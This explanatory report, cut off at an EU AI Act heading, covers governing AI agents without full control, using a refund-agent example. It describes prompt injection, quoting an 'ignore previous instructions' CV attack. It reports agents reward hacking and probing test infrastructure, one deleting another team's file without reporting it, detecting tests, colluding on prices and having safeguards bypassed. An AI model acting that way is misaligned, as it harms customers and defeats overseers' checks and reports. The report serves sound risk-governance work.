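# Governing AI risk without full control of AI systems

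## What does it mean to govern an AI system without fully controlling it?

AI governance means deciding how people may use artificial intelligence and who answers for the results. Governments do this through laws and regulators. Companies do it by deciding what a system may do, how much money it may handle, who checks it, who can switch it off, and who pays when it gets something wrong.

Most rules of this kind hold people responsible for a process on the old assumption that they control it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption through four regulatory regimes in the UK and the EU. The assumption can fail when an AI system makes decisions and carries them out without human approval. The company is still responsible, but the system chooses the steps, and the company may not be able to predict them.

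### Agents, developers and deployers

A chatbot produces text, and the reader decides what to do with it. An AI agent takes actions through software tools, such as sending a payment, with little or no approval of each step. Under the definitions in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the DRCF, a joint forum of four UK regulators, an agent uses the information it finds to plan and complete a multi-step task. Searching for information is not enough to make a system an agent, since many AI assistants do that too. In Reed and colleagues' description, the person decides what to achieve and the agent decides how to do it.

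OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent runs in an ordinary chat window and can either answer a question or act on a website. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, treats this as a governance problem because users may not realise which of their requests will trigger a real action.

Suppose a retailer runs a refund agent on a vendor's model. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, and pays or refuses. It makes 100,000 decisions a year, or 400 per working day, and the average refund is £40. If it approved every request, it would pay out about £4 million a year. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists refunds among the jobs that firms already give to agents, mostly within tight limits and often with staff taking over the harder cases.

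The vendor here is the developer, the organisation that trains the AI model. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. These terms vary. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider", and Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for a firm that adapts a model for shops or banks before selling it on.

No single company controls the whole chain from developer to retailer, and each knows something the others do not. The developer knows where its model tends to fail, but does not know that a retailer is using it to issue refunds. The retailer knows its customers and its returns policy, but may never have heard of a weakness that the developer found in testing.

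### Control and influence

Control is the ability to make a system behave as intended, and to detect and correct it in time when it does not. Influence is the weaker ability to make an outcome more or less likely without guaranteeing it. If the retailer writes "never refund the same item twice" into the agent's instructions, it has only influence, because the agent will probably comply but might not. The retailer has control over second refunds if its payment software rejects them whatever the agent decides, as long as that software works.

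*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) states its aim as getting as much useful work as possible out of a system while keeping the expected damage from rule-breaking within acceptable bounds. Expected damage is the chance of each kind of breach multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all kinds. An organisation that governs this way manages its rate of failure without promising that the rate will be zero.

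People disagree about whether this still counts as control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In one of its examples, a delivery company plans routes, hires drivers and offers bonuses, and the parcels arrive. The company controls the deliveries even though it only influences the driving. By the same reasoning, the retailer could lack control over any particular refund and still control the results it cares about, such as whether customers get what they are owed and whether losses stay small.

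Chin and colleagues also discuss two sceptics, Watson and Brezovec, who consider control a fantasy because outsiders can only disturb a complex system, not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the sceptics' own advice, to watch how a system operates and shape the conditions around it, is very close to what they themselves mean by control. Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. But controlling a system "reliably" requires experience of how it responds. A delivery company has years of experience of how drivers respond to a bonus, while a retailer that switched on its refund agent last month has little to go on.

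### The control loop and how it breaks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes control as a loop in which someone observes the state of a system, compares it with what was intended, and corrects it when the two differ. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines and living things. A thermostat, the usual example, measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. For the refund agent, observing means recording what it decided and why. Comparing means checking those decisions against the returns policy. Correcting could mean reversing a payment, changing the agent's instructions or switching it off temporarily.

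Observation fails when records are missing, late or unrepresentative. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that cuts routes based on data from its timetable app, and so overlooks elderly passengers who do not use the app. The retailer will likewise miss most overpayments if it learns about mistakes only from complaints, because customers who receive too much money seldom complain.

Comparison fails when people misread the facts or have no clear standard to hold them against. If the retailer extends its returns period over Christmas and nobody updates the reviewers' checklist, the reviewers will approve refusals that break the shop's own policy. The CMA's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), includes a similar worked example, in which an agent does not always take the extended returns policy into account. A similar failure occurred on a larger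 scale at OpenAI in May 2026, when engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

Correction fails when nobody can act, or when people act in the wrong place. The retailer's staff might spend a week rewriting the agent's instructions when the fault is in the order database. Or they might know exactly what is wrong but have no permission to pause the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore distinguish technical control (whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to do so).

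A loop can be too slow even when every step works. At 400 decisions a day, a fault that takes five working days to find and fix may affect 2,000 requests. If the agent wrongly paid all of them at the average amount, the loss would be £80,000. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that when a system changes faster than the people responsible can understand and act, they may lose practical control while keeping formal authority.

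### Three situations that people confuse

When a manager says "we don't fully control it", the statement can describe three quite different situations.

No company, including the developer, can guarantee that a language model will correctly interpret every message from an annoyed customer.

**Another company controls the model.** If the model begins to misread a certain kind of complaint, the vendor could retrain it, but the retailer can only request that, work around the problem or switch vendors. Many deployers are in this position, since almost all the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

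**The organisation could control it but has not tried.** The retailer can cap the size of a refund, keep a log and list the agents its departments run. If it has done none of these, neither the technology nor the vendor is to blame for the lack of control.

The only limits to accept are on what anyone can guarantee and on what another company will let a customer change. The retailer still has things to do within those limits, because it chose its vendor and could have asked for better information before it signed. It is a mistake to call neglect a limit, but a convenient one, because when an agent fails, outsiders can't see whether anyone could have controlled it.

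Sorting a real problem into the right group can take work. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm at the end of the chain may not know about a risk in the system it uses. A supplier may know about the risk but keep quiet for commercial reasons. The supplier that created the risk may not know about it. Or the risk may come from interactions between several companies' technologies and appear only once the system is running. The retailer can use its contract to require the vendor to disclose known weaknesses, but the vendor has nothing to disclose yet if a weakness arises only when its model interacts with the retailer's order system.

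*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the developer's side. A developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a customer connects its model to particular tools in a particular setting, so managing those risks has to continue after deployment. Some of that work therefore falls to the customer, here the retailer, however capable the vendor is. Vendors could abuse this arrangement. *Regulating AI Agents* points to evidence that software suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management onto customers, which undermines risk management when those customers have no practical means of doing it.

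### What technology executives report

Between January and April 2026, the IBM Institute for Business Value (IBM's research arm) and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives, including chief information officers and chief technology officers. The respondents came from 33 geographies and 19 industries. Most worked for large organisations, with average annual revenue (or budget, for public bodies) of $14.4 billion and about 33,500 employees.

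In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), two-thirds of the technology leaders surveyed said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control. Seventy per cent said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track, and 77% said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it. Only 11% felt completely prepared for the number of AI agents they expected to deploy over the following year. The average organisation expected to have 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey, and had recorded 54 incidents with agents in the previous 12 months. IBM's *AI Investment in UKI is set to surge 67% by 2028* (2026) found similar results in the UK and Ireland, where 62% reported accountability without full control and 13% felt fully prepared, though these figures are rough because there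 were only 130 respondents.

These findings warrant caution, partly because IBM sells AI governance products and consulting. Its report recommends building governance into AI systems from the start, so the company gains if executives feel unprepared. The answers are also self-reported, and an inspection might not confirm what executives believe about their systems. In its press release, IBM (2026) calls the control gap "growing", but a single round of questions cannot establish growth.

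Another weakness of the two-thirds figure is that it does not distinguish between the three situations. An executive who cannot get a straight answer from a vendor and an executive who never asked for a list of the company's agents would both say yes. The proportion even looks too low if the question is read literally. Chin and colleagues argue that nobody ever has absolute control over anything. If so, every executive should have said yes, and the third who did not must have read "fully" more loosely or had too much confidence in their systems.

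The 70% figure is easier to interpret, because an organisation can, at least in principle, find out what its own departments have installed. More than two-thirds of the executives also said that business units bypass the IT department to adopt AI. This suggests that organisations could have much of the control they now lack.

### Responsibility without a guarantee

On one view, an organisation should stay responsible for what its AI does, stop promising that the AI will behave perfectly, and focus on what the organisation can decide. The retailer would tell its board that the agent will sometimes refund the wrong person. It would then decide, for example, how large a refund the agent may pay without staff approval, which requests go to staff, and who can shut the agent off.

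British regulators already hold organisations responsible for what their AI agents do. The CMA says a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A breach of consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The DRCF likewise says that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's duty to comply with the law.

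This position faces two objections. Some legal scholars, including Fraser and Suzor, whose work Reed and colleagues draw on, argue that accountability makes sense only where the same party has both the knowledge and the ability to control. A deployer may have too little of either, and punishing it for a fault in someone else's model may change nothing. The opposite objection is that companies could use "we never promised perfection" to excuse failures, and that a company that cannot control an agent well enough for the job should not use one.

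## Why can full control not be guaranteed?

Some limits on control come from how language models work and may be permanent. Others come from how companies behave, and ordinary effort could reduce them. A company can fairly say it never promised perfection only if nobody could have kept that promise.

### Learned behaviour and the limits of testing

Programmers write ordinary software as rules. If the retailer's payment program contains the rule "reject any refund above £200", an engineer can read it and know what will happen to a refund of £201. Developers instead train a language model on enormous amounts of text and feedback, using an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve. The finished model contains no rule about broken kettles that anyone could look up. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this because, as Reed and colleagues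 point out, its explanation may sound plausible but need not be true.

The remaining option is testing, which covers only a sample of what customers might write. Suppose the retailer tries the refund agent on 1,000 past messages and it handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The retailer can therefore be fairly confident that the agent fails less than 0.3% of the time. At 100,000 decisions a year, however, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 300 wrong decisions. To be equally confident of fewer than ten a year, the retailer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

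Even this calculation holds only if future messages resemble the sample. They may not, for instance if the shop starts selling a new kind of product or some customers work out which wording gets a refund. The agent may change too. Reed and colleagues describe "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate, so a test result can go out of date.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so good test results may overstate how well they behave in ordinary use. This problem may grow as models get better at detecting tests.

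Better training can reduce the failure rate, and larger tests can measure it more precisely. But for any system that accepts free text, tests will probably never cover everything a customer might write.

### Instructions and data

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows someone else's instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in December 2025 that this weakness may never go away. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, set out the argument as the centre's technical director for platforms research. (The NCSC does not disclose most of its staff's surnames.)

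In David C's example, a recruiter uses a language model to score whether each CV meets the requirements of a job. The recruiter's software puts the instruction and the CV into a single prompt. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows the hidden text, the candidate has influenced a system they could never log in to. A customer could try the same thing on the refund agent by adding a line to a complaint about a kettle.

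Many security professionals see this as a new version of an old attack called SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types, such as a name, directly into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it, and can then read or change records they shouldn't have access to.

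SQL injection can be fixed with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database treats anything in the gap as a value, never as part of the command. This works whatever the visitor types, so engineers don't have to foresee each attack.

Language models have no equivalent of the gap. A model receives one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV are both part of that sequence. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark where the outside material begins, or scan that material for attacks. David C accepts that such measures can make attacks harder, but argues that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and outside material that the technology does not make. A filter that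 blocks "ignore previous instructions" will miss the same request in other words, and an attacker can reword it endlessly.

David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary program with this flaw, but David C argues that they cannot fully fix a language model. Because some risk remains after safeguards, known as residual risk, organisations have to limit what a successful attack could do, and should consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate that risk.

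The argument is strong, but it isn't a proof. David C sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and the reasoning applies to current language models. A future design might process instructions and data separately, but a company buying an agent today can't count on that. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists cases in which attackers have already used prompt injection to uncover the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant.

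Companies were slow to protect themselves even from SQL injection, an attack that they could properly prevent. The Record links it to breaches in the 2010s at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, among others. According to David C, websites adopted better defaults only after a decade of such breaches.

### Failures that arise between agents

A company can test every agent it runs and still be surprised by what they do together. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe a customer who receives credits from several service agents. Each credit is within the issuing agent's limit, but the total exceeds the company's cap on compensation.

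Suppose the retailer adds one agent to handle late deliveries and another to win back unhappy customers. Each of its three agents may give a customer up to £50, but company policy allows a total of £100 per customer. Someone who contacts all three could collect £150 without any agent breaking its own limit. The failure is easy to miss because every request ends with a satisfied customer. Ma and colleagues therefore record separately whether the agents completed the task and whether the organisation's rule held. They attribute a breach to the interaction between agents only when the record shows where their work connected and how that contributed to the breach.

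The retailer could fix this particular fault by having its payment software add up all credits to the same customer. Other faults are harder to remove. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 kinds of group failure. In one, AI sellers began keeping prices high without being told to cooperate. Warnings against such behaviour were often not enough when nothing in the simulated environment enforced them. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents alone cannot prevent these failures. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly states that safe agents do not automatically form a safe group.

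Bad behavior can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

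Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The cheating also carried over to new problems. When the new problem had an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. Because Vaid changed what the agents saw and held other conditions fixed, the experiments are good evidence that seeing cheats causes the cheating. They do not show how often agents in real companies get the opportunity to cheat.

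*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the underlying problem the "single-agent evaluation gap". Some behaviour appears only when agents interact, so tests of one agent at a time will miss it. The paper also warns that agents built on the same model share blind spots. If the retailer uses a second agent built on the same model to check the first one's refunds, the checker may make the same mistake.

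Engineers can fix each of these failures once they know about it, but the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Five agents form ten pairs. The 1,661 agents that the average organisation in IBM's survey expected to have would form almost 1.4 million. Most pairs would never exchange a message, and a company can reduce the number that do, but it is unlikely to test all the combinations that remain.

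### Use that nobody records

Nobody can supervise an agent they don't know exists, and IBM's survey suggests that IT departments often lose track of what other teams install. Agents can also arrive inside software that a company already uses. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an analysis of misbehaviour by AI agents, cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% a year earlier. The projection does not measure how many agents go unrecorded, but if it is even roughly right, a company that lists only the agents it deliberately bought will miss some.

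A complete list can also go out of date. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that organisations routinely repurpose and recombine AI systems after someone has classified their risk. The retailer might approve an assistant for drafting replies to customers, and a team might later connect it to the payment system. The register would still list it only as a tool for drafting replies. Paz offers no new data, but ordinary time pressure could be enough to cause a change like the one in this example.

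Unrecorded use of AI agents is the limit on control that organisations can reduce the most, because keeping a list of agents and checking it against what staff use requires no scientific discovery. Some unrecorded use will probably remain in any large organisation.

### How much models differ

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety and security of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams.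 It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The results varied enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
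| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Even the best model cheated occasionally, and the worst cheated in a share of runs nearly 80 times as large, so a company's choice of model can matter a great deal. The vendor is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Google's models appear both at 8.0% and at the bottom of the table.

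Small differences in score deserve less attention, because Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a rival scoring 3% or 6% might be no better or worse. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### What a test score means for one company

The retailer cannot reliably predict its cases of cheating by multiplying 0.8% by its 100,000 decisions, which would give 800 a year. Gray Swan did not test the retailer's agent with its instructions, order system and customers. The true figure could be far lower if refunds offer few chances to cheat, or higher if the retailer's setup has a weakness that the scenarios lack.

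The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A model could score 4% by cheating in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem, while another company using the same model might see no cheating.

A good score on tests for cheating does not carry over to other kinds of failure either. Faisal reports that the ranking looks very different for prompt injection, where Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest. Outside tests, other failures may draw more complaints than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild, the project behind the analysis that cites Gartner, has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier put 43.4% of them under "overeagerness" and 6.0% under reward hacking. It rated almost four-fifths of the incidents as negligible or minor, and 121 as severe.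 The reports are unverified and come from people who chose to post them, so they cannot show how often agents fail, but they do suggest that a company should test for more than cheating.

Testers may also miss some cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants known opportunities to cheat so that software can automatically detect when they are used. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise says its figures reflect what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

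Uncertainty about how AI models behave can be large. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read answer files in the test's infrastructure. An earlier study that Kouremetis cites found cheating in only 3.4% of successful attempts. Different models and methods may explain part of the gap, but a buyer who had seen only the earlier figure would have thought the problem minor.

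A public score is therefore most useful for deciding which models to consider. To learn how an agent will behave in its shop, the retailer has to test it there, with the shop's own tools and kinds of request, and keep checking after customers start using it.

### Improvement without a guarantee

Failure rates can fall. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Companies can also lower the rates themselves through their instructions to the models. Kouremetis gave each of the 22 models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and 8.5% of the time when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

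The same experiment shows why a lower rate is not a guarantee. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and in four models the instructions led to more cheating. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Fourteen models had no successful cheats under the strictest instructions, but they were tested on only 23 tasks. By the same arithmetic as for the refund agent, that record is compatible with a true rate of about 12%.

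Narrow systems can offer stronger guarantees. Suppose the retailer replaces its agent with a form on which the customer picks one of ten reasons and one of 20 product categories, and the software calculates the number of days since the purchase, from 0 to 365. That makes 73,200 possible combinations, and a computer can check every one against the returns policy. As long as the software runs as written, the retailer can guarantee that the form will apply the policy correctly to whatever the customer enters. But the form can't handle a complaint that fits none of the ten reasons, and handling such complaints is much of the reason for using a language model.

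Self-driving vehicles are somewhere in between. Reed and colleagues note that regulation in such cases tends to rely on testing and certification before use, and that the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what is effectively a driving test. Such a certificate is evidence that a vehicle performs well at a defined job, but it doesn't prove that the vehicle will do so on every road. A general-purpose agent is harder to certify even to that standard, because each customer gives it a different job.

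An improvement can be worth making even if it doesn't guarantee correct results. If the refund agent wrongly pays 1% of its 100,000 requests a year, at the average refund of £40, the retailer loses £40,000 a year. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would save £36,000 of that, even though nobody could promise that the next refund would be right.

However, losses can rise even when error rates fall. If the retailer halved the agent's error rate but gave it four times as many requests, the agent would make twice as many mistakes. The mistakes might also become more serious. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more harmful, even if they cheat no more often.

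## Which parts of an AI system can an organisation influence?

An organisation that cannot guarantee how a model will behave can still decide much of what surrounds it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes an agent as a language model plus its tools, instructions and memory. The wider system also includes access controls, monitoring and any connections to other agents. Staff procedures, the vendor contract, the law and competition are also part of the model's surroundings, though they are outside the software.

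### The system layer by layer

An organisation decides some matters itself and merely influences others. It responds when others settle the matter and it has to adapt.

The table applies these words to four kinds of organisation. In the table, the developer is a company that sells access to its model. The last column covers firms that run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that anyone with suitable computers can run it.

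| Layer | Developer | Firm building on a vendor's model | Firm buying a finished product | Firm running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and weights | Decides how to train; influences the resulting behaviour | Responds, unless the vendor offers extra training | Responds | Decides on extra training; responds to the original training |
| Model and version | Decides what to release and retire | Decides among versions on offer; responds to withdrawals | Responds, unless the product offers a choice | Decides, and can keep one version indefinitely |
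| Standing instructions | Decides its own wording; influences behaviour | Decides the wording; influences behaviour | Decides only what the settings allow | Decides the wording; influences behaviour |
| Data the system reads | Responds to what customers supply | Decides the sources; influences what outsiders write | Decides which of its records to connect | Decides the sources; influences what outsiders write |
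| Tools and permissions | Decides which tools its service supports | Decides | Decides within the settings | Decides |
| Permitted uses and users | Decides its terms; influences actual use | Decides within the vendor's terms | Decides within the vendor's terms | Decides within the licence |
| Surrounding work process | Influences through guidance | Decides | Decides | Decides |
| Logging | Decides for its own service | Decides for its own software; responds to gaps in the vendor's records | Responds to what the product records | Decides |
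| Recovery | Decides whether to restore an older version | Decides on fallbacks; influences the vendor's repairs | Decides on manual fallbacks; influences the vendor's repairs | Decides, and makes its own repairs |
| Contracts | Decides its standard terms | Decides whether to sign; influences the terms | Decides whether to sign; influences the terms | Decides whether to accept the licence |
| Competitors and law | Responds; may influence by lobbying | Responds | Responds | Responds |

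The four organisations can at most influence how the model behaves. A firm that runs an open-weight model makes the most decisions, and nobody can withdraw the copy on its computers, but it has to secure the system, add filters and find faults itself. A firm that buys a finished product leaves most of that work to the vendor but has fewer choices.

### What the retailer decides

The retailer cannot retrain its vendor's model, but it chooses what the refund agent reads and can correct its own returns policy and order records. It cannot stop a customer from writing something misleading, although it can ask for an order number and a photograph of the kettle.

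The organisation has the firmest control over what the agent may pay and to whom. It could set the payment software to allow a refund only for a recorded order, up to the price paid, and to the card the customer used. A customer who fooled the agent might still get a £40 refund they weren't owed, but could not have £4,000 sent to a stranger's account.

The retailer also decides which customers may use the agent and what happens after the agent refuses someone. It could let the agent handle household orders, leave business orders to staff, and give every refused customer a way to reach a person.

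The retailer can see the message, the order and the payment in its logs, but not what happened inside the vendor's service. It can cancel a refund that it has not yet sent, but once the money arrives it may have to ask the customer to return it. Holding each refund for a day would give the retailer more control, but the delay could be hard to keep if a rival promised instant refunds and customers complained about the wait.

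### Levers over a vendor

Some model names refer to a fixed version, and others to whichever version is the vendor's latest. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on Tuesday, 24 November 2026, and will keep updating it regularly. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use instead. Without changing anything itself, a retailer that relied on "chat-latest" could have found its agent judging broken kettles differently on Wednesday than on Monday.

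With a fixed version, the retailer chooses when to upgrade. It can run 1,000 past messages through the old and new versions and have staff read the cases where they decide differently. It should also test the software around the model. Anthropic warns developers that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects two settings that force a model to use a tool. If the retailer's software used either setting to make the agent look up each order, those requests would fail until an engineer rewrote the code.

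Vendors eventually retire fixed versions too, so the length of notice matters. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI's notice varies by type of model. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an independent guide, lists three months or more for some specialised models and as little as two weeks for previews, with less if safety or compliance requires it. A business that builds its refund process on a preview may therefore have only two weeks to replace it.

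Buyers of finished products also depend on the product maker's timetable for withdrawing models. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September. Four were Claude models, but Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice applies when Anthropic retires a model, not when GitHub removes one from Copilot.

Contracts can also give a customer information. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) advises managers to seek audit rights, access to models and independent validation. A mid-sized retailer probably won't get to inspect a leading model, but it has a better chance of getting an outside auditor's report and a promise that the vendor will report serious faults by a set deadline. The deadline matters because each working day of delay would expose another 400 requests to the fault.

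If a vendor refuses reasonable terms, a customer with an alternative can leave. A second vendor is little help in an emergency unless engineers have already connected and tested its model. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* suggests rehearsing the switch by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow.

Even a tested alternative can fail at the same time as the system it is meant to replace. eWeek calculated that the outages on 3 September 2026 affected ChatGPT, Claude and Grok simultaneously for 93 minutes. Info-Tech Research Group points out that the incidents show a company can lose several alternatives at once, though they do not prove a common cause.

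The retailer could fall back on its staff. If each request took ten minutes, 400 requests would take about 67 hours, or a full day's work for nine people. The retailer would need to find those nine people to cover a whole day, although it could queue the less urgent requests.

Large customers can lose access too. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, an AI coding tool, after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor's maker. Shah and Kalia reported that the deal was worth $60 billion.

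OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor after SpaceX acquired the company, saying in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership, but Cursor's managers had negotiated a notice period that gave them time to adapt. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, proposing to end access on 12 November, 76 days later, but refused to supply future models in the meantime. Developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

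### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had no time to prepare for a loss of access. The company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

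Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across Copilot the same day.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and disputed the decision in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but it complied. It therefore could no longer decide who could use its product.

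When Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, customers could still use its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every direct and indirect connection to the suspended models, disable or reroute it, and record when access ended and which model replaced it. Before switching, companies should check whether promises to their own customers, rules on data or testing requirements call for further review.

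Gartner advised companies to choose a substitute for each job according to its risk instead of relying on Anthropic's automatic fallback. It also advised them to pause any job where worse quality would be unacceptable. For the retailer, an assistant that drafts product descriptions could switch at once, while the refund agent should first pass the comparison on past messages.

Customers also tried to change the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. The government lifted it on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The letter may have helped, but Anthropic had also spent those weeks working with officials on a new safeguard.

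When the service returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a customer who had chosen Fable 5 could get some answers from another model. A vendor can still change the filters around a model after a customer has fixed its version.

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the suspension began, so few companies can have depended on it heavily. Losing a model after a year of use would probably disrupt a business far more.

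### An inventory of systems and agents

A company could follow the lawyers' advice only if it knew where it was using Fable 5. An inventory lists the AI systems and agents in an organisation. Bain, a consultancy, recommends a central registry of every agent in use, in development or on trial. Each entry would record the agent's owner, permissions, degree of autonomy, lifecycle stage and permitted models.

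The retailer's entry for its refund agent might name the head of customer service as owner and give the exact model version. It would list the order database, returns policy and payment system, and record where the logs are and who takes over if the agent stops. OmbuLabs, a software firm, considers a spreadsheet enough for a basic inventory.

Finding every system takes more work than designing the list. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key, the code a program uses to identify itself to the service. The export covers software that calls Anthropic directly under the company's own account, but not models inside other suppliers' products. MyBusinessFuture warns that buyers often do not know which model such a product contains. The retailer has to ask each supplier which models it uses and what happens when one becomes unavailable. Expense claims may reveal tools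 that staff bought without telling anyone.

Without an inventory, the retailer can't set every agent's permissions or test a replacement for every model it uses. Someone has to update the inventory whenever an agent gains a tool or switches models.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

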